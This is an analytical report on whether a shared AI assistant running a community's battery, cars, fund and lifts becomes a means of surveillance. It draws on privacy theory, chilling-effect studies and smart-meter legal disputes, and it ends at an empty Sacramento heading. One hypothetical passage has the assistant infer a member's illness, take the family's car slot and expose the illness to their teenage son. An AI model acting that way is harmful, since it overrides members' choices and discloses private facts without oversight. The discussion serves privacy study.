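# Can an AI assistant coordinate a community without becoming a means of surveillance?

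## The problem and an example community

People who live near one another often share things that run short when everyone wants them at once, such as power from a common battery, a car or an emergency fund. Someone has to decide who gets what and when. A volunteer with a rota can do this, and now software can too. A shared assistant is an AI system that several members of a community use to allocate common resources, or to match people who need help with people who offer it. It uses information about members, such as when they are home, what they earn and where they need to go. Whoever holds this information gains some power over the people it describes, so a community that adopts an assistant for convenience may also create a way to watch its members. Whether an assistant can coordinate a community without enabling surveillance depends partly on the technology and partly on who runs the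 community and who can check them.

### Forty households

In an invented example community, forty households share a battery that stores solar power during the day and can charge three cars each evening. They also own two other cars in common. They pay into a fund that helps with food and rent, and some of them volunteer to drive neighbours to appointments. One AI assistant runs all of this. Members message it from their phones to get a charging slot, a car booking, a payment from the fund or a driver. The members are the people the assistant serves. The organisers, here a committee of three neighbours, run the community's affairs through it. The operator is the company that runs the software and holds its data.

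Suppose fifteen households have their own electric cars. With three charging slots a night, or twenty-one a week, each car gets one or two. An assistant with no information about members can only give slots to whoever asks first. A retired couple whose car is nearly full might plug in at six and leave no slot for a nurse who has to drive forty miles before dawn. The assistant could prevent this if it knew when each car had to leave and how much charge it had left. Knowing each household's electricity usage would help too, because on an evening when everyone cooks at once, the battery may not have enough left for the third car. The assistant might also ask whether anybody depends on powered medical equipment, since that home should come first in a blackout, but it would then be collecting information about members' health.

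The two shared cars need a calendar, or two families could turn up for the same car on Saturday morning. But a calendar alone lets someone hold a car all day for a twenty-minute errand. To allocate the cars better, the assistant would ask how long each trip takes, where it goes and, when two requests clash, what it is for. A hospital visit should take priority over a trip to buy shelves, but the assistant can give it priority only if the member discloses it.

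Distributing the fund well requires information about need. If it has $2,000 to give out this month, an equal split gives each household $50, which is too little to keep anyone housed. Paying whoever asks first favors people who are quick or unembarrassed. A sensible allocation would take into account each household's income, rent, arrears and size, and for food, allergies and diet as well. Many people keep these facts from their own relatives.

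Lifts are different again, because nobody can arrange one without sharing information. The driver needs at least an address and an appointment time. If the assistant has no record that a passenger uses a wheelchair, it may send a car that can't take one. The hardest case is a woman whose violent former husband is one of the volunteers. To avoid sending him to her door, the assistant or a person has to know that he is a danger to her, and that is more dangerous information than anything else in the system.

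### What the assistant is and what it stores

These assistants are built around a language model, a program that a company has trained on a very large amount of text. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) explains that ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, produces an answer by predicting the words most likely to appear next after the user's request. The most likely words are not always true, and the policy warns users not to rely on them for facts. In the forty-household community, the assistant might send a confident message that someone had a charging slot last night when they did not.

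A model on its own keeps nothing between conversations. The software around it provides memory by storing text about the user and adding it to the model's input later. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how this changed in ChatGPT. From April 2024, the system saved notes during a conversation, mostly when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which builds a picture of the user from past chats. A stronger version followed in 2026. It picks up details the user mentions in passing, without being asked to remember them, and updates them over time, so that a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one.

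A member who asks a shared assistant for a later charging slot "because Dad's scan is at nine" mentions the scan only to explain a request about electricity. The older design would probably have lost that detail when the conversation ended, but the newer one may keep it. Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, advertises the same ability in its own assistant, Muse. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse can act on details that a person mentioned only once, and can recall friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations. Those friends may never have used Muse, a concern Krištopaitytė (2026) discusses in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*.

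The other large source of information is connected accounts, which a user permits an assistant to read or act in. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, names email, the car and the home among the systems that people can connect, and Muse can also write its own connections to services for which Meta has not prepared one. According to OpenAI's Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), the company's Dots assistants can reach more than 4,000 apps. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that Muse users can grant permission to read without permission to write, and can limit access to one task or one period of time. The forty households would connect the battery's meter, the car calendar, the fund's bank account and perhaps the drivers' own diaries, and the assistant would then receive data that no member had typed.

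Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots are both agents, meaning assistants that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Each runs on a computer in its company's cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts. Some of those people will have tried Muse once and left. OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September, and its *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents". *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a Dot on a personal account at first required a subscription starting at $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to its cheaper Plus plan in every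 country where it sells that plan.

Most of what people do with these agents is personal business. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) collected examples from users who said Muse had cancelled forgotten subscriptions and negotiated a lower internet bill. Some of it involves a whole household. Tom's Guide's *I used Meta Muse as an AI house manager* describes handing over the administration of a family of five, whose calendar included football games, dentists and therapy appointments. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example closer to the forty households, in which a Dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts. Even there, the assistant works for one person, the organiser, and the volunteers are only names in that person's account.

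There is little evidence about assistants that run a whole community's resources. The closest long-term experience comes from older systems, mainly smart electricity meters and the records of mutual-aid groups, and this report uses it in several places where direct evidence is missing.

### Who can see what it stores

The organisers, the operator, public authorities, intruders and the members themselves might all access the community's data. What each can see depends on the product and the settings, and the current rules at OpenAI and Meta show roughly how much this varies.

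Members are likely to think of the organisers last when they consider who could see what they write. Under OpenAI's policy of May 2026, the administrators of a business account may access and control the account of anyone who joins it, including what that person has written. A committee that bought such a plan for forty households would have this power over its neighbours' accounts. However, OpenAI does not by default use content from business workspaces to improve its models, whereas it may use content from personal accounts, depending on the user's settings. Choosing a business plan can therefore reduce members' exposure to OpenAI while increasing their exposure to the neighbours who administer the plan.

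The operator's staff can also sometimes read content on its consumer services. OpenAI limits this access to authorised employees and contractors, logs it, and gives four grounds for it: investigating abuse or a security incident, support and troubleshooting, legal matters, and improving models where the user has not opted out. It removes chats from its systems within 30 days of a user clearing them, unless it has already de-identified them or must keep them for security or legal reasons. The same help page asks people not to enter sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review or use, which is reasonable advice for a chatbot but hardly possible for a rent fund to follow.

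Meta instead gives each Muse user a separate virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated on Meta's hardware, which holds that person's data and passwords. Meta keeps the contents away from its advertising systems. Sheasha acknowledges that some data leaves the machine to run the model and measure the system's performance. Fried (2026) pointed out in *Meta's new motto* that Meta may train its models on people's interactions with Muse unless they switch this off. At launch, Meta promised that later in 2026 it would offer a version encrypted with a key that only the user holds, so that the company could not read the contents.

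The law can oblige an operator to give data to authorities, and OpenAI's policy also allows disclosure when the law does not require it, for example to protect someone's safety. Intruders can also take data without the operator's consent. Patrick Wardle, a Mac security specialist quoted by ABC News, warned that the access Muse needs to function could let malicious software on a user's machine secretly take over that person's digital life.

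Members may have the poorest view of what the assistant stores about them. ChatGPT offers a summary page where users can review and correct what the system remembers, but OpenAI acknowledges that the page may leave things out, according to *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* (Tom's Guide). The problem is worse in a shared system, since some of what the assistant stores about a member will come from other members.

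### The argument

The worry about shared assistants can be set out as an argument with four premises.

1. Allocating shared resources well takes information about members.
2. Whoever holds that information gains power over them.
3. An AI assistant collects, infers and combines more than a paper rota or a spreadsheet does.
4. No arrangement gives a community the coordination while withholding the power.

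If all four hold, the coordinator becomes a means of surveillance, meaning the systematic collection of information about identifiable people by someone able to use it to influence or control them. This is true even if the committee is kind and the company scrupulous, because somebody could still use the system against the forty households.

To deny the first premise, one would have to show that a community can share well while its coordinator learns little or nothing. This is not absurd for the charging slots. A strict rota wastes some slots, but neighbours can swap. It fails for lifts, because of the door and the address. A more promising argument is that the coordinator needs only limited information. To run the fund, perhaps it needs to know only that a household falls below some threshold, and never its income. Press coverage of personal agents tends to assume that they need much more.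 Fried calls an agent without sensitive data "essentially useless", and AP's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026) makes the same claim in its headline. But those agents take on any errand one person can think of. Dividing three charging slots is a much narrower job and may require much less information.

Anyone who rejects the second premise has to explain how a person can have information about others without gaining power over them. Suppose an organiser can see who is behind on rent. If payments follow a published rule and members can appeal a refusal, the organiser cannot use that knowledge to withhold money from a rival. But he can still tell other people who is behind, so a convincing explanation must cover disclosure as well as decisions.

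The third premise is a factual comparison, and the case for it rests on the assistant's ability to combine records. For example, household 17's electricity use might rise on weekdays, someone there might book two lifts a week to the same clinic, and the family might then apply to the rent fund for the first time. The assistant could easily infer that a wage earner is ill and off work, though nobody has told it so. With paper records, three different volunteers would each have seen only one of these facts. But small communities gossip, and all forty households can see a rota on the hallway wall. An assistant might well reveal less to the neighbours than paper does, and more to the operator. Denying the premise would require comparing a real assistant, with the memory and connections the community would actually give it, with a real committee that uses a spreadsheet.

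The fourth premise is the most vulnerable, because it is a claim that no suitable arrangement exists, and one working example would refute it. Such an arrangement might rely on cryptography that hides individual records from the operator, on rules that make the organisers answerable to members, or on both. It would have to handle lifts and rent as well as charging slots, at a price forty households can pay. The premise also depends on what "withholding the power" means. If any remaining power counts, the premise is trivially true, since even a driver who knows where you live has some power over you. The version that matters to a community deciding whether to adopt an assistant is that no affordable arrangement leaves the organisers and operator with so little power that members can keep it in check.

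## When keeping records becomes surveillance

Any community that shares things has to keep records, and most of those records harm nobody. For example, a list of who has the spare key is useful to everyone on it. So the second premise, that whoever holds information about members gains power over them, is too broad. Testing it requires a way to tell an ordinary record from a means of control.

### Two definitions

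In *Surveillance*, the sociologist David Lyon (2022) defines surveillance as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" that aims to influence, manage, protect or direct people. By this definition, both a health department that tracks infections and a secret police force practise surveillance. Lyon adds that data can make a person visible even when no operator is paying attention to them.

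Christian Fuchs, who studies media and society, argues that "surveillance" should refer only to information-gathering that involves domination, coercion or some form of violence. He calls information-gathering that cares for people and benefits everyone "monitoring". He counts a camera that parents point at a sick baby and the continuous heart trace of a cardiac patient as monitoring, but speed cameras and supermarket loyalty cards as surveillance. If the same word describes watching a sick baby and spying by secret police, he argues, critics have no distinct word for the spying, and officials can more easily present it as normal. He concedes that people may dispute where he draws the boundary and that monitoring can easily turn into surveillance.

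Fuchs's definition of surveillance can't be applied until someone has worked out who gains and who suffers, which is what a community is trying to find out about its assistant. Lyon's is too broad, since it includes a school register. The definition in the argument above falls between the two. It counts record-keeping as surveillance only if the holder can use the records to influence or control people, even if the holder means well. "Monitoring" can then keep its narrower meaning of checking whether people follow the rules of a shared resource, a practice that Elinor Ostrom found in communities that had managed such resources for generations. Such checking may or may not amount to surveillance.

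### A loan book, a pair of curtains and a kettle

A tool library's loan book lists the borrower, the tool and the date. Lyon's definition probably covers it, because it is systematic and names people, while Fuchs would probably call it monitoring, because everyone benefits when tools are returned. The librarian can use the book to embarrass a man about an overdue ladder and refuse to lend him another tool. This gives her very little power over him, and he can end it by returning the ladder, so the loan book is ordinary record-keeping. But suppose she also sits on the rent fund's committee, and sees that a man who says he has no work borrows a tile cutter every weekday. The same entries now give her more power, because she could use them to threaten his support from the fund.

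A woman who sees at noon that the curtains across the road are still closed, and knocks to check on the man who lives there, is caring for him. She may know far more about him than any loan book could show, but she keeps no record and will forget the curtains within days. He can also see her curtains. If she began to write down when he got up and who visited him, it would become surveillance, even if she did it out of affection.

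The forty households' assistant could do her job more reliably. Suppose an old man who lives alone boils a kettle at seven every day, and one morning his electricity use stays flat until ten. The assistant messages a neighbour, who goes round. To recognise the change as unusual, the assistant needs weeks or months of his readings, which also show when he gets up, when he is away and perhaps when somebody stays the night. The alert may help him, but it depends on a file that would be useful to a burglar or an interfering relative. Whether this is surveillance depends largely on whether he asked for it, whether he can switch it off and who gets the message. If the message goes to a daughter who wants him to move into a care home, she could use a year of alerts to argue for the move, when he agreed only to have somebody check on him.

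The daughter's use of the alerts is an example of function creep, the use of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines the term more exactly as a change that transforms what a data system properly does, but so gradually that people don't notice, which makes the change open to dispute. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objects that such definitions treat function creep as an exception, when the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. For a shared assistant, the essay's view seems nearer the truth, because someone can put its records to a new use by typing a question, whereas with a paper loan book they would have to copy out the entries. In Sacramento, a utility has already put customers' electricity records to a new use by passing them to the police.

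### The argument from domination

In all of these cases, somebody uses the data. But republican political philosophers, named after the Roman republic and not the American party, hold that a person can lose freedom even to someone who never does anything to him. Their standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave comes and goes as he pleases, but only as long as his master allows it, so he isn't free. Philip Pettit calls this condition domination. One person dominates another to the extent that she can interfere in his choices and he has no control over how she uses that ability. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) describes a view on which any degree of domination takes away some freedom.

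Applied to personal data, the argument runs as follows.

1. A person loses freedom when somebody else can interfere in her choices and she cannot control how they use that ability, even if they never use it.
2. Detailed knowledge about a person gives its holder that ability.
3. So anyone who holds detailed knowledge about a person, and whom she cannot control, makes her less free, whether or not they ever use it.

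To conclude that the holder wrongs her, we must also assume that it is wrong to reduce someone's freedom in this way without good reason.

Roberts (2015), in *A republican account of the value of privacy*, uses this reasoning to explain cases that are awkward for other theories. Suppose someone secretly copies a member's records but never uses them, and the member never finds out. Roberts argues that she has still lost some freedom, because someone now has power over her that she cannot check. She would have lost none if freedom were just the absence of interference. *How to be free when the state is watching* (2025) applies the same idea to governments, and concludes that a state capable of mass surveillance can dominate citizens before it surveils anybody.

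For a shared assistant, the second step, from knowledge to power, matters most. According to Pettit, someone can interfere in another person's choice by taking an option away, attaching a penalty to it, or misleading the person about it. An organiser who can read the community's data could do any of these. He could search a rival's bookings for a technical breach and suspend her from the car scheme. He could hint to a family that people will hear about their application to the fund. And he could keep the woman with the violent former husband away from a members' meeting by mentioning that the man is likely to come, a trick that works only because he knows whom she fears.

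The republican argument is sound, however, only where a person who knows a sensitive fact also has the means to act on it and nobody to stop him. An engineer in another country who can see that household 9 charges its car on Tuesdays has almost no way to affect that household. The organiser who knows about the arrears has several, because he helps to run the fund and talks to the neighbours every day. A community can therefore weaken such a person's power by collecting fewer sensitive facts, taking away his means of acting on them, or giving members some control over him.

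### Objections and replies

Critics can reply that almost anyone has the capacity to interfere with others. Any adult in the street could put a brick through a window, and if that counts as domination, everyone dominates everyone. Republicans answer that domination comes in degrees, and that the police, the neighbours and the prospect of having to pay for the glass all restrain the brick-thrower. This seems right, and the checks on the misuse of information are unusually weak. A rumour can start without anyone noticing, and the damage can't be repaired the way a window can. But this answer also changes the complaint from holding data to holding it without checks.

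The philosopher Niko Kolodny makes a deeper challenge, which Pettit sets out to answer. Kolodny thinks the evil to worry about is subordination, where some people stand as inferiors to others. On that view, forty neighbours who all know one another's business have less to complain of than forty whose business only three organisers know. Someone persuaded by this might want to open the committee's records to everybody, which would make the neighbours more equal but endanger the woman hiding from her former husband.

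Members agreed to the record-keeping when they joined, but a member's agreement answers the objection about domination only so far as she can later withdraw it, take her data out, and still get a lift to the hospital. Agreement matters to republicans because a power that a person controls doesn't dominate her. If a man who spends too quickly asks the treasurer to hold back his payment until rent day, the treasurer interferes with his choices on his instructions, and he can call it off. Members rarely have that kind of control when they consent to an assistant. They agree once, at sign-up, to uses that nobody has listed. A family that can't pay its rent is in no position to refuse. Some of what the assistant stores about a member also comes from other members, who could consent only for themselves.

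Privacy campaigners should take most seriously the objection that a well-informed community may be less dominated overall. Suppose twelve of the forty households rent from one landlord, who raises their rents one at a time. Organisers who know this can bargain for all twelve together. In a blackout, neighbours who know which home has a breathing machine can get there first. Republicans have to count these gains, because the landlord's unchecked power is domination too. But organisers seldom need all the information they hold to achieve them. To bargain, they may need only the number of tenants and the size of the increases. A list of names and arrears would be more useful to the landlord, who could use it to decide which household to press first. So the objection justifies collecting some information, but doesn't settle who should be able to read it.

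### Four parties who may gain the power

The data may give power to the operator, the organisers, other members or outside authorities, and these differ in what they can do with it. The operator can read many records but has little interest in any one household. The organisers have fewer records but much more interest in each household. Other members have no official power, but they live nearby, and for the woman in the example the person to fear is a volunteer driver. Authorities can fine or imprison people, though they usually have to get the data from somebody else first.

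A safeguard that works against one of these parties may do nothing against another. The table shows how four common safeguards would probably work for the forty households.

| Safeguard | Operator | Organisers | Other members | Outside authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption with a key that only the organisers hold | Cannot read the records | No effect | No effect | Must go to the organisers for readable records |
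| A published rule for payments, with appeals | No effect | Less room for favouritism, but not for gossip | No effect | No effect |
| Members see only their own entries | No effect | No effect | Much less to see | No effect |
| Deletion after one month | Has one month of records, if it really deletes them | Have one month, plus whatever they copied or remember | Less to find | Can obtain one month |

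Encryption is the safeguard most likely to give people a false sense of security. Meta has promised a version of Muse with a key that only the user holds, but in a shared assistant somebody has to decide who "the user" is. If the committee holds the key, members' neighbours can still read the records even though Meta can't. Rules that make the committee treat members fairly, meanwhile, don't protect the records if the operator receives a court order. Deletion helps to some extent against all four parties, but it also erases the old readings that establish the old man's baseline and the evidence of a member who says that the committee unfairly refused her the car last spring.

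### An operator who never looks

If the operator stores every message, booking and meter reading from the forty households for ten years, and no employee ever opens a file, it isn't obvious that anything has happened to the members. American intelligence agencies have relied on this intuition. *Surveillance by Algorithm*, by the security expert Schneier, cites an official definition under which the government has "collected" electronic data only after processing it into a form that someone can understand. James Clapper, as director of national intelligence, compared the stored data to a library where people take down and read very few of the books. Schneier objects that, by this definition, a friend with thousands of books in his house has collected only the ones he has read.

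Even though the members have so far suffered no harm, a republican would object if only company policy kept the files closed. A new policy, a new owner or a court order could then open ten years of records at once, and the members would have no say. If the operator doesn't have the key, it can't read the records even if it wants to, and most of the objection no longer applies.

In the example, the operator never looks, but in the third year a member can't tell an operator who will never look from one who hasn't looked yet. She has to decide what to tell the assistant without knowing which she is dealing with. One can think her complaint is reasonable without accepting the whole republican theory of freedom, since ordinary caution about the next ten years supports it too. But her complaint is smaller than that of someone whose file the staff have read, and arguments that treat holding records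 and reading them as equally bad are hard to believe.

### Data that only software reads

Software may be the only reader of much of what an assistant stores. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in December 2005 that such reading is harmless. The press had just revealed that the US National Security Agency was intercepting communications without warrants. In a *Washington Post* article that Outside the Beltway's *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* quotes at length, Posner wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". He argued that a computer is not sentient, and that by picking out the few messages that might matter, it keeps intelligence officers from reading the rest. He thought the only valid reason to forbid people from inspecting those few was the fear that officials would use them to blackmail or intimidate political enemies,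 a danger he considered remote in a government that leaks so much.

Posner's point has some force in a small community. The woman with the violent former husband may well prefer software that never pairs her with one particular driver to a human coordinator who has to know why. Many people seem to share the feeling. *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023) reports a survey experiment that varied what college students in two regions of China were told about surveillance operations. Digital surveillance was less likely than surveillance by people to undermine the students' trust in one another. Xu's explanation is that no human intrudes on their private lives. He also offers this as a possible reason why digital surveillance has spread so far, which is not reassuring, because people may object less to software only because they don't notice it.

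Healy (2005), in *Posner forgets himself*, accepted that computers aren't sentient but regarded that as part of the problem. People in organisations choose what the software looks for, and he saw little reason to expect that they would do anything with better tools except use them as widely as possible. The law professor Daniel Solove, whose reply Outside the Beltway also quotes, found Posner inconsistent, because in a 2004 case about hospital records Posner had held that disclosing a patient's record would invade her privacy even if nobody could ever work out who she was. The ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, pointed out that a more intelligent reader, human or machine, notices more subtleties in the material and so has more to flag or keep. Posner was writing about programs that searched for names and phone numbers, whereas a language model can work out from three unrelated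 requests that somebody has lost a job.

Posner's argument also depends on the software only sorting. In his example, nothing happens until an officer reads a message and makes a decision. An assistant such as Muse or Dots can act on what it reads. Suppose the community's assistant has inferred from household 17's records that the wage earner is ill. It gives the family's usual car slot to someone else, because the commute seems to have stopped, and sends a message offering help with meals. A teenage son sees the message on the kitchen tablet before his parents have told him anything. The assistant has taken away the family's car slot and revealed the parents' secret, although no organiser or employee has read any of the family's data.

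It is unclear who has dominated whom here. A program may not be able to dominate anybody, but the people who write its instructions can, and so can an organiser who asks it which households are in trouble and gets an answer without opening a file. If nobody oversees the program, the family faces decisions that no one has checked, which is no better. Posner's claim remains plausible for software that sorts data but cannot act on it or give anybody the results, though a community would have little reason to install such an assistant.

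### Whether being watched changes lawful behaviour

Some of the harm may come before anyone interferes, if people who feel watched give up things they have every right to do. Researchers call this a chilling effect. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), by Festic, Büchi and colleagues, is one careful attempt to measure it. They use "dataveillance" to mean the automatic and continuous collection and analysis of people's digital traces.

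The researchers recruited a representative sample of internet users in German-speaking Switzerland and analysed the 827 who answered at least 12 of 19 prompts over six weeks in 2023. Each prompt showed a notification and a short news article on a sensitive subject. For each prompt, the researchers randomised whether the notification and article mentioned data collection, with a 70 per cent chance that they did. For abortion, for example, one version reported a new ban in American states, and the other reported that women were deleting period-tracking apps for fear of how others might use the data. Participants thought the study was about news reading. After each article, they rated how comfortable they would be sharing an opinion on the subject online. The researchers also asked them to search for related information and paste in a link, and on some subjects to answer a personal question,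 such as whether they had had a Covid vaccination. Participants could decline these requests.

Each participant saw both versions over the six weeks, so the researchers could compare the same person's responses to each. After reading about data collection, participants' comfort with sharing an opinion fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they would do the search fell by about 13 per cent, and the odds that they would answer the personal question fell by about 23 per cent. These effects are small. Over the same six weeks, comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points for other reasons, which is more than it fell after reading about data collection. People who by chance saw more of the data-collection articles were somewhat less comfortable searching overall, but did not clearly differ on the other two outcomes.

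Random assignment makes the direction of the effect believable, but reading about surveillance is milder than being under it. The articles raised participants' sense of being watched only from 3.69 to 3.77 out of 5, probably because they already felt watched. Articles on two topics didn't raise it at all, so the researchers dropped those topics from the analysis. One was household electricity use, so the results don't cover the data that a community battery would produce. The study also measured stated comfort and small acts within a survey rather than what people do at home. Most of the 33 participants who later joined discussion groups said they had behaved much as they do in ordinary life. Others said they normally hold back more and had relaxed because they trusted the university, so the researchers suspect that they underestimated the effect.

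There is also evidence from everyday behavior, though the causes are harder to isolate. Jonathon Penney, who describes his research in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, compared traffic to 48 privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles before and after the June 2013 revelations about the National Security Agency. Views fell significantly, according to a summary by Festic and colleagues, although other changes that summer may have contributed. People with more to fear may react more strongly. Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds* reports on a United Nations study that took testimony from 152 activists and described the effects as profound. However, activists' testimony can't show how common such effects are among people who just want to charge a car.

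All of this research concerns companies and governments rather than neighbours. The effect of a shared assistant could be weaker, because members know the organisers and may trust them, or stronger, because a neighbour's opinion can matter more than a distant agency's. The effect would also be hard to detect. If a family decides not to apply to the rent fund because three people on their street would read the application, the assistant has nothing to record, and the committee will assume the family is managing fine.

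## What disputes over smart meters have shown

An electricity grid is a shared resource, and for more than fifteen years grid companies have collected detailed data about people's homes to run the grids better. The disputes that followed show what can happen to household data when someone starts collecting it for a good reason and keeps collecting it.

### What the meters record

A traditional meter counts the total electricity a home has used, and someone comes to read it a few times a year. A smart meter records how much the home uses in each interval, usually fifteen minutes to an hour, and sends the readings to the utility. The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a publicly owned utility in California, first rolled out smart meters between 2009 and 2011, and its customers now have about 750,000. According to SMUD's *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025),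 a court brief, the utility receives hourly readings from them every four hours, while its staff visit the roughly 700 traditional meters once every three months. SMUD therefore gets 8,760 readings a year from each smart meter, compared with four from each traditional one. If the smart meters recorded usage every fifteen minutes, it would get 35,040 from each.

Grid operators have good reasons to want interval readings. They must match supply to demand at every moment, and a local transformer can overheat if a whole street draws too much power at once. The readings let a utility charge more at busy hours, forecast demand and see where the network is close to its limit. SMUD's meters can also send a "last gasp" signal when they go offline, which alerts the utility to a fallen pole or a blown fuse. Westrich (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Analytics for Smart Meter (AMI) Data*, adds that the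 data can help utilities integrate renewable power and advise customers on saving energy. The forty households have the same problem on a small scale when they decide whether their battery can charge a third car tonight.

These jobs need different amounts of detail, though. To protect a transformer, the operator needs the street's total electricity use. To bill by time of day, it needs each home's total for each price period. To detect an outage, it needs only a signal that the power has gone out. None of these jobs obviously requires a year of hourly readings stored under a family's name, but a utility that collects such readings for one purpose has them available for all the others.

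### From a load curve to a household's day

A graph of a home's power use over time is called a load curve. In the 1980s George Hart, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out how to split a house's load curve into separate curves for its appliances, a technique now known as load disaggregation. His *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring* (1992) describes a method for doing this.

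1. Measure the home's total power about once a second.
2. Find the sudden steps up and down between steady periods.
3. Group together steps of the same size.
4. Pair each step up with a later step down of the same size, which gives the time that one appliance was on.
5. Identify the appliance by comparing its steps with those of known appliances.

Hart also measured reactive power, which flows back and forth between the supply and devices such as motors without doing useful work. This let him tell a motor from a heater that draws the same number of watts.

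Suppose one of the forty homes is using a steady 200 watts at dawn. At 7.00 its power use jumps to 1,700 watts, and at 7.04 it drops back to 200, so something that draws 1,500 watts, probably a kettle, ran for four minutes. A later rise of 120 watts that lasts a quarter of an hour and recurs all day and night suggests a fridge. A fridge runs whether or not anyone is home, but somebody has to switch on a kettle. If only the fridge switches on between 8.10 and 5.40, the house is probably empty then, and if that happens every weekday, the residents probably go out to work.

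This reasoning can fail. Two appliances may draw the same power, a timer may turn on the lights in an empty house, and a person who reads by the window all afternoon leaves no trace in the readings. Longer intervals make the inference harder, because each reading combines everything that happened during the interval. The table shows how much the kettle adds to the readings if the rest of the house stays at 200 watts.

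| Interval | Reading without the kettle | Reading with the kettle | What else could explain the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 200 watts | 1,700 watts, for four minutes | Another 1,500-watt heater |
| 15 minutes | 0.05 kWh | 0.15 kWh | A 400-watt appliance on throughout |
| 1 hour | 0.20 kWh | 0.30 kWh | A 100-watt television on throughout |
| 1 day | 4.80 kWh | 4.90 kWh | Almost anything |

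In 2012, Ulrich Greveler and colleagues showed that they could identify what a television was playing from smart meter readings taken every two seconds, because the set they tested drew more power in bright scenes. In *Occupancy Detection from Electricity Consumption Data* (2013), Wilhelm Kleiminger and colleagues detected whether anyone was home in five Swiss households with more than 80 per cent accuracy. But people are at home most of the time, so a program that always guessed "home" would also do well.

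Half-hourly readings can reveal something about the people in a house, even though they are too coarse to pick out a kettle reliably. In *Revealing household characteristics from smart meter data* (2014), Christian Beckel and colleagues used a year and a half of readings from 4,232 Irish homes to predict facts such as whether the main earner had a job. For many of these facts, they were right more than 70 per cent of the time. An insurer or a burglar could use predictions that accurate across thousands of homes, but they are too unreliable to justify acting against any one family.

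Removing names doesn't solve the problem. Westrich gives the example of a home that uses a lot of power at night because of medical equipment. Anyone who knows about the equipment could find that home in a list without names. He considers daily or weekly totals far safer to publish than fifteen-minute readings. Utilities can also add random noise to totals (explained in a later section).

### The Netherlands: a compulsory meter

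In 2008 the lower house of the Dutch parliament voted to make smart meters compulsory in every home. The meters would have sent grid operators an electricity reading every fifteen minutes and a gas reading every hour. Anyone who refused one would have risked a fine of up to €17,000 or six months in prison.

The Dutch consumers' association, the Consumentenbond, asked two legal scholars at Tilburg University, Colette Cuijpers and Bert-Jaap Koops, whether the plan was lawful. They tested it against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life and the home. A state may interfere with that right only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society". European judges read "necessary" strictly, so the state has to show a pressing need and a proportionate measure, and it should not use an intrusive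 method where a milder one would do.

Detailed readings show when people are at home and some of how they live, so compulsory collection interferes with private life. Saving energy is a legitimate aim. The plan was weakest on necessity, because the government had not shown why saving energy required every home to send a reading every 15 minutes. People can learn to use less from a display in their kitchen, without sending data to anyone. Cuijpers and Koops concluded that the compulsory scheme would violate Article 8, and in April 2009 the Senate refused to pass it.

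Parliament approved a revised scheme in 2011. Households could now refuse a smart meter, or accept one and tell the operator not to read it remotely. The operator normally read a meter every two months, with extra readings for events such as moving house, and generally needed the household's consent to read it daily or more often. The meter also has a socket for a display or an app, so a family can watch its own use almost live without sharing that data with the operator.

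This design protects people better than a promise not to look at the readings, because an operator can't misuse quarter-hourly readings that it never received. But an operator that gets only six readings a year from a home can't learn from them about the evening peak on that street, so it has to measure the peak at the transformer or ask people for more data. The forty households can supply that data cheaply by putting a meter on the battery itself.

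### Naperville: a reasonable search

The American dispute began in Naperville, Illinois, where the city runs the electricity supply. With a federal grant, the city replaced residents' meters with smart ones that recorded use every fifteen minutes, and it stored the data for up to three years. Residents could ask for a meter with its radio switched off, but it still recorded the same data. A group called Naperville Smart Meter Awareness sued under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government.

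In 2018 a federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, held that collecting the readings was a search. The judges relied on a 2001 Supreme Court case in which police had pointed a thermal camera at a house to detect the heat of lamps for growing cannabis. The Supreme Court had called that a search because the police learned about the inside of a home by using a device that the public did not generally have. The Seventh Circuit thought smart-meter data could reveal at least as much.

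The city replied that residents had shared the data voluntarily, as people share the numbers they dial with a phone company. The judges disagreed, reasoning that residents had made no real choice to share it because they had to buy their electricity from the city and could not refuse the meter.

The group still lost, because the Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches. City utility staff collected the data to run the grid, not to prosecute anyone. They didn't have to enter the home, and the city's policy was to refuse police requests that came without a warrant or court order. The judges weighed this limited intrusion against lower costs and a more reliable supply, and found the search reasonable.

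The judges wrote that their conclusion might change if a city collected readings more often than every fifteen minutes, or if police or officials outside the utility could get at the data more easily. They added that Naperville could have avoided the dispute by giving residents a real chance to consent. So a decision about who may see the data could make the same meter unlawful, even with the same readings, and residents might never hear about that decision.

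### Sacramento: searches for the police

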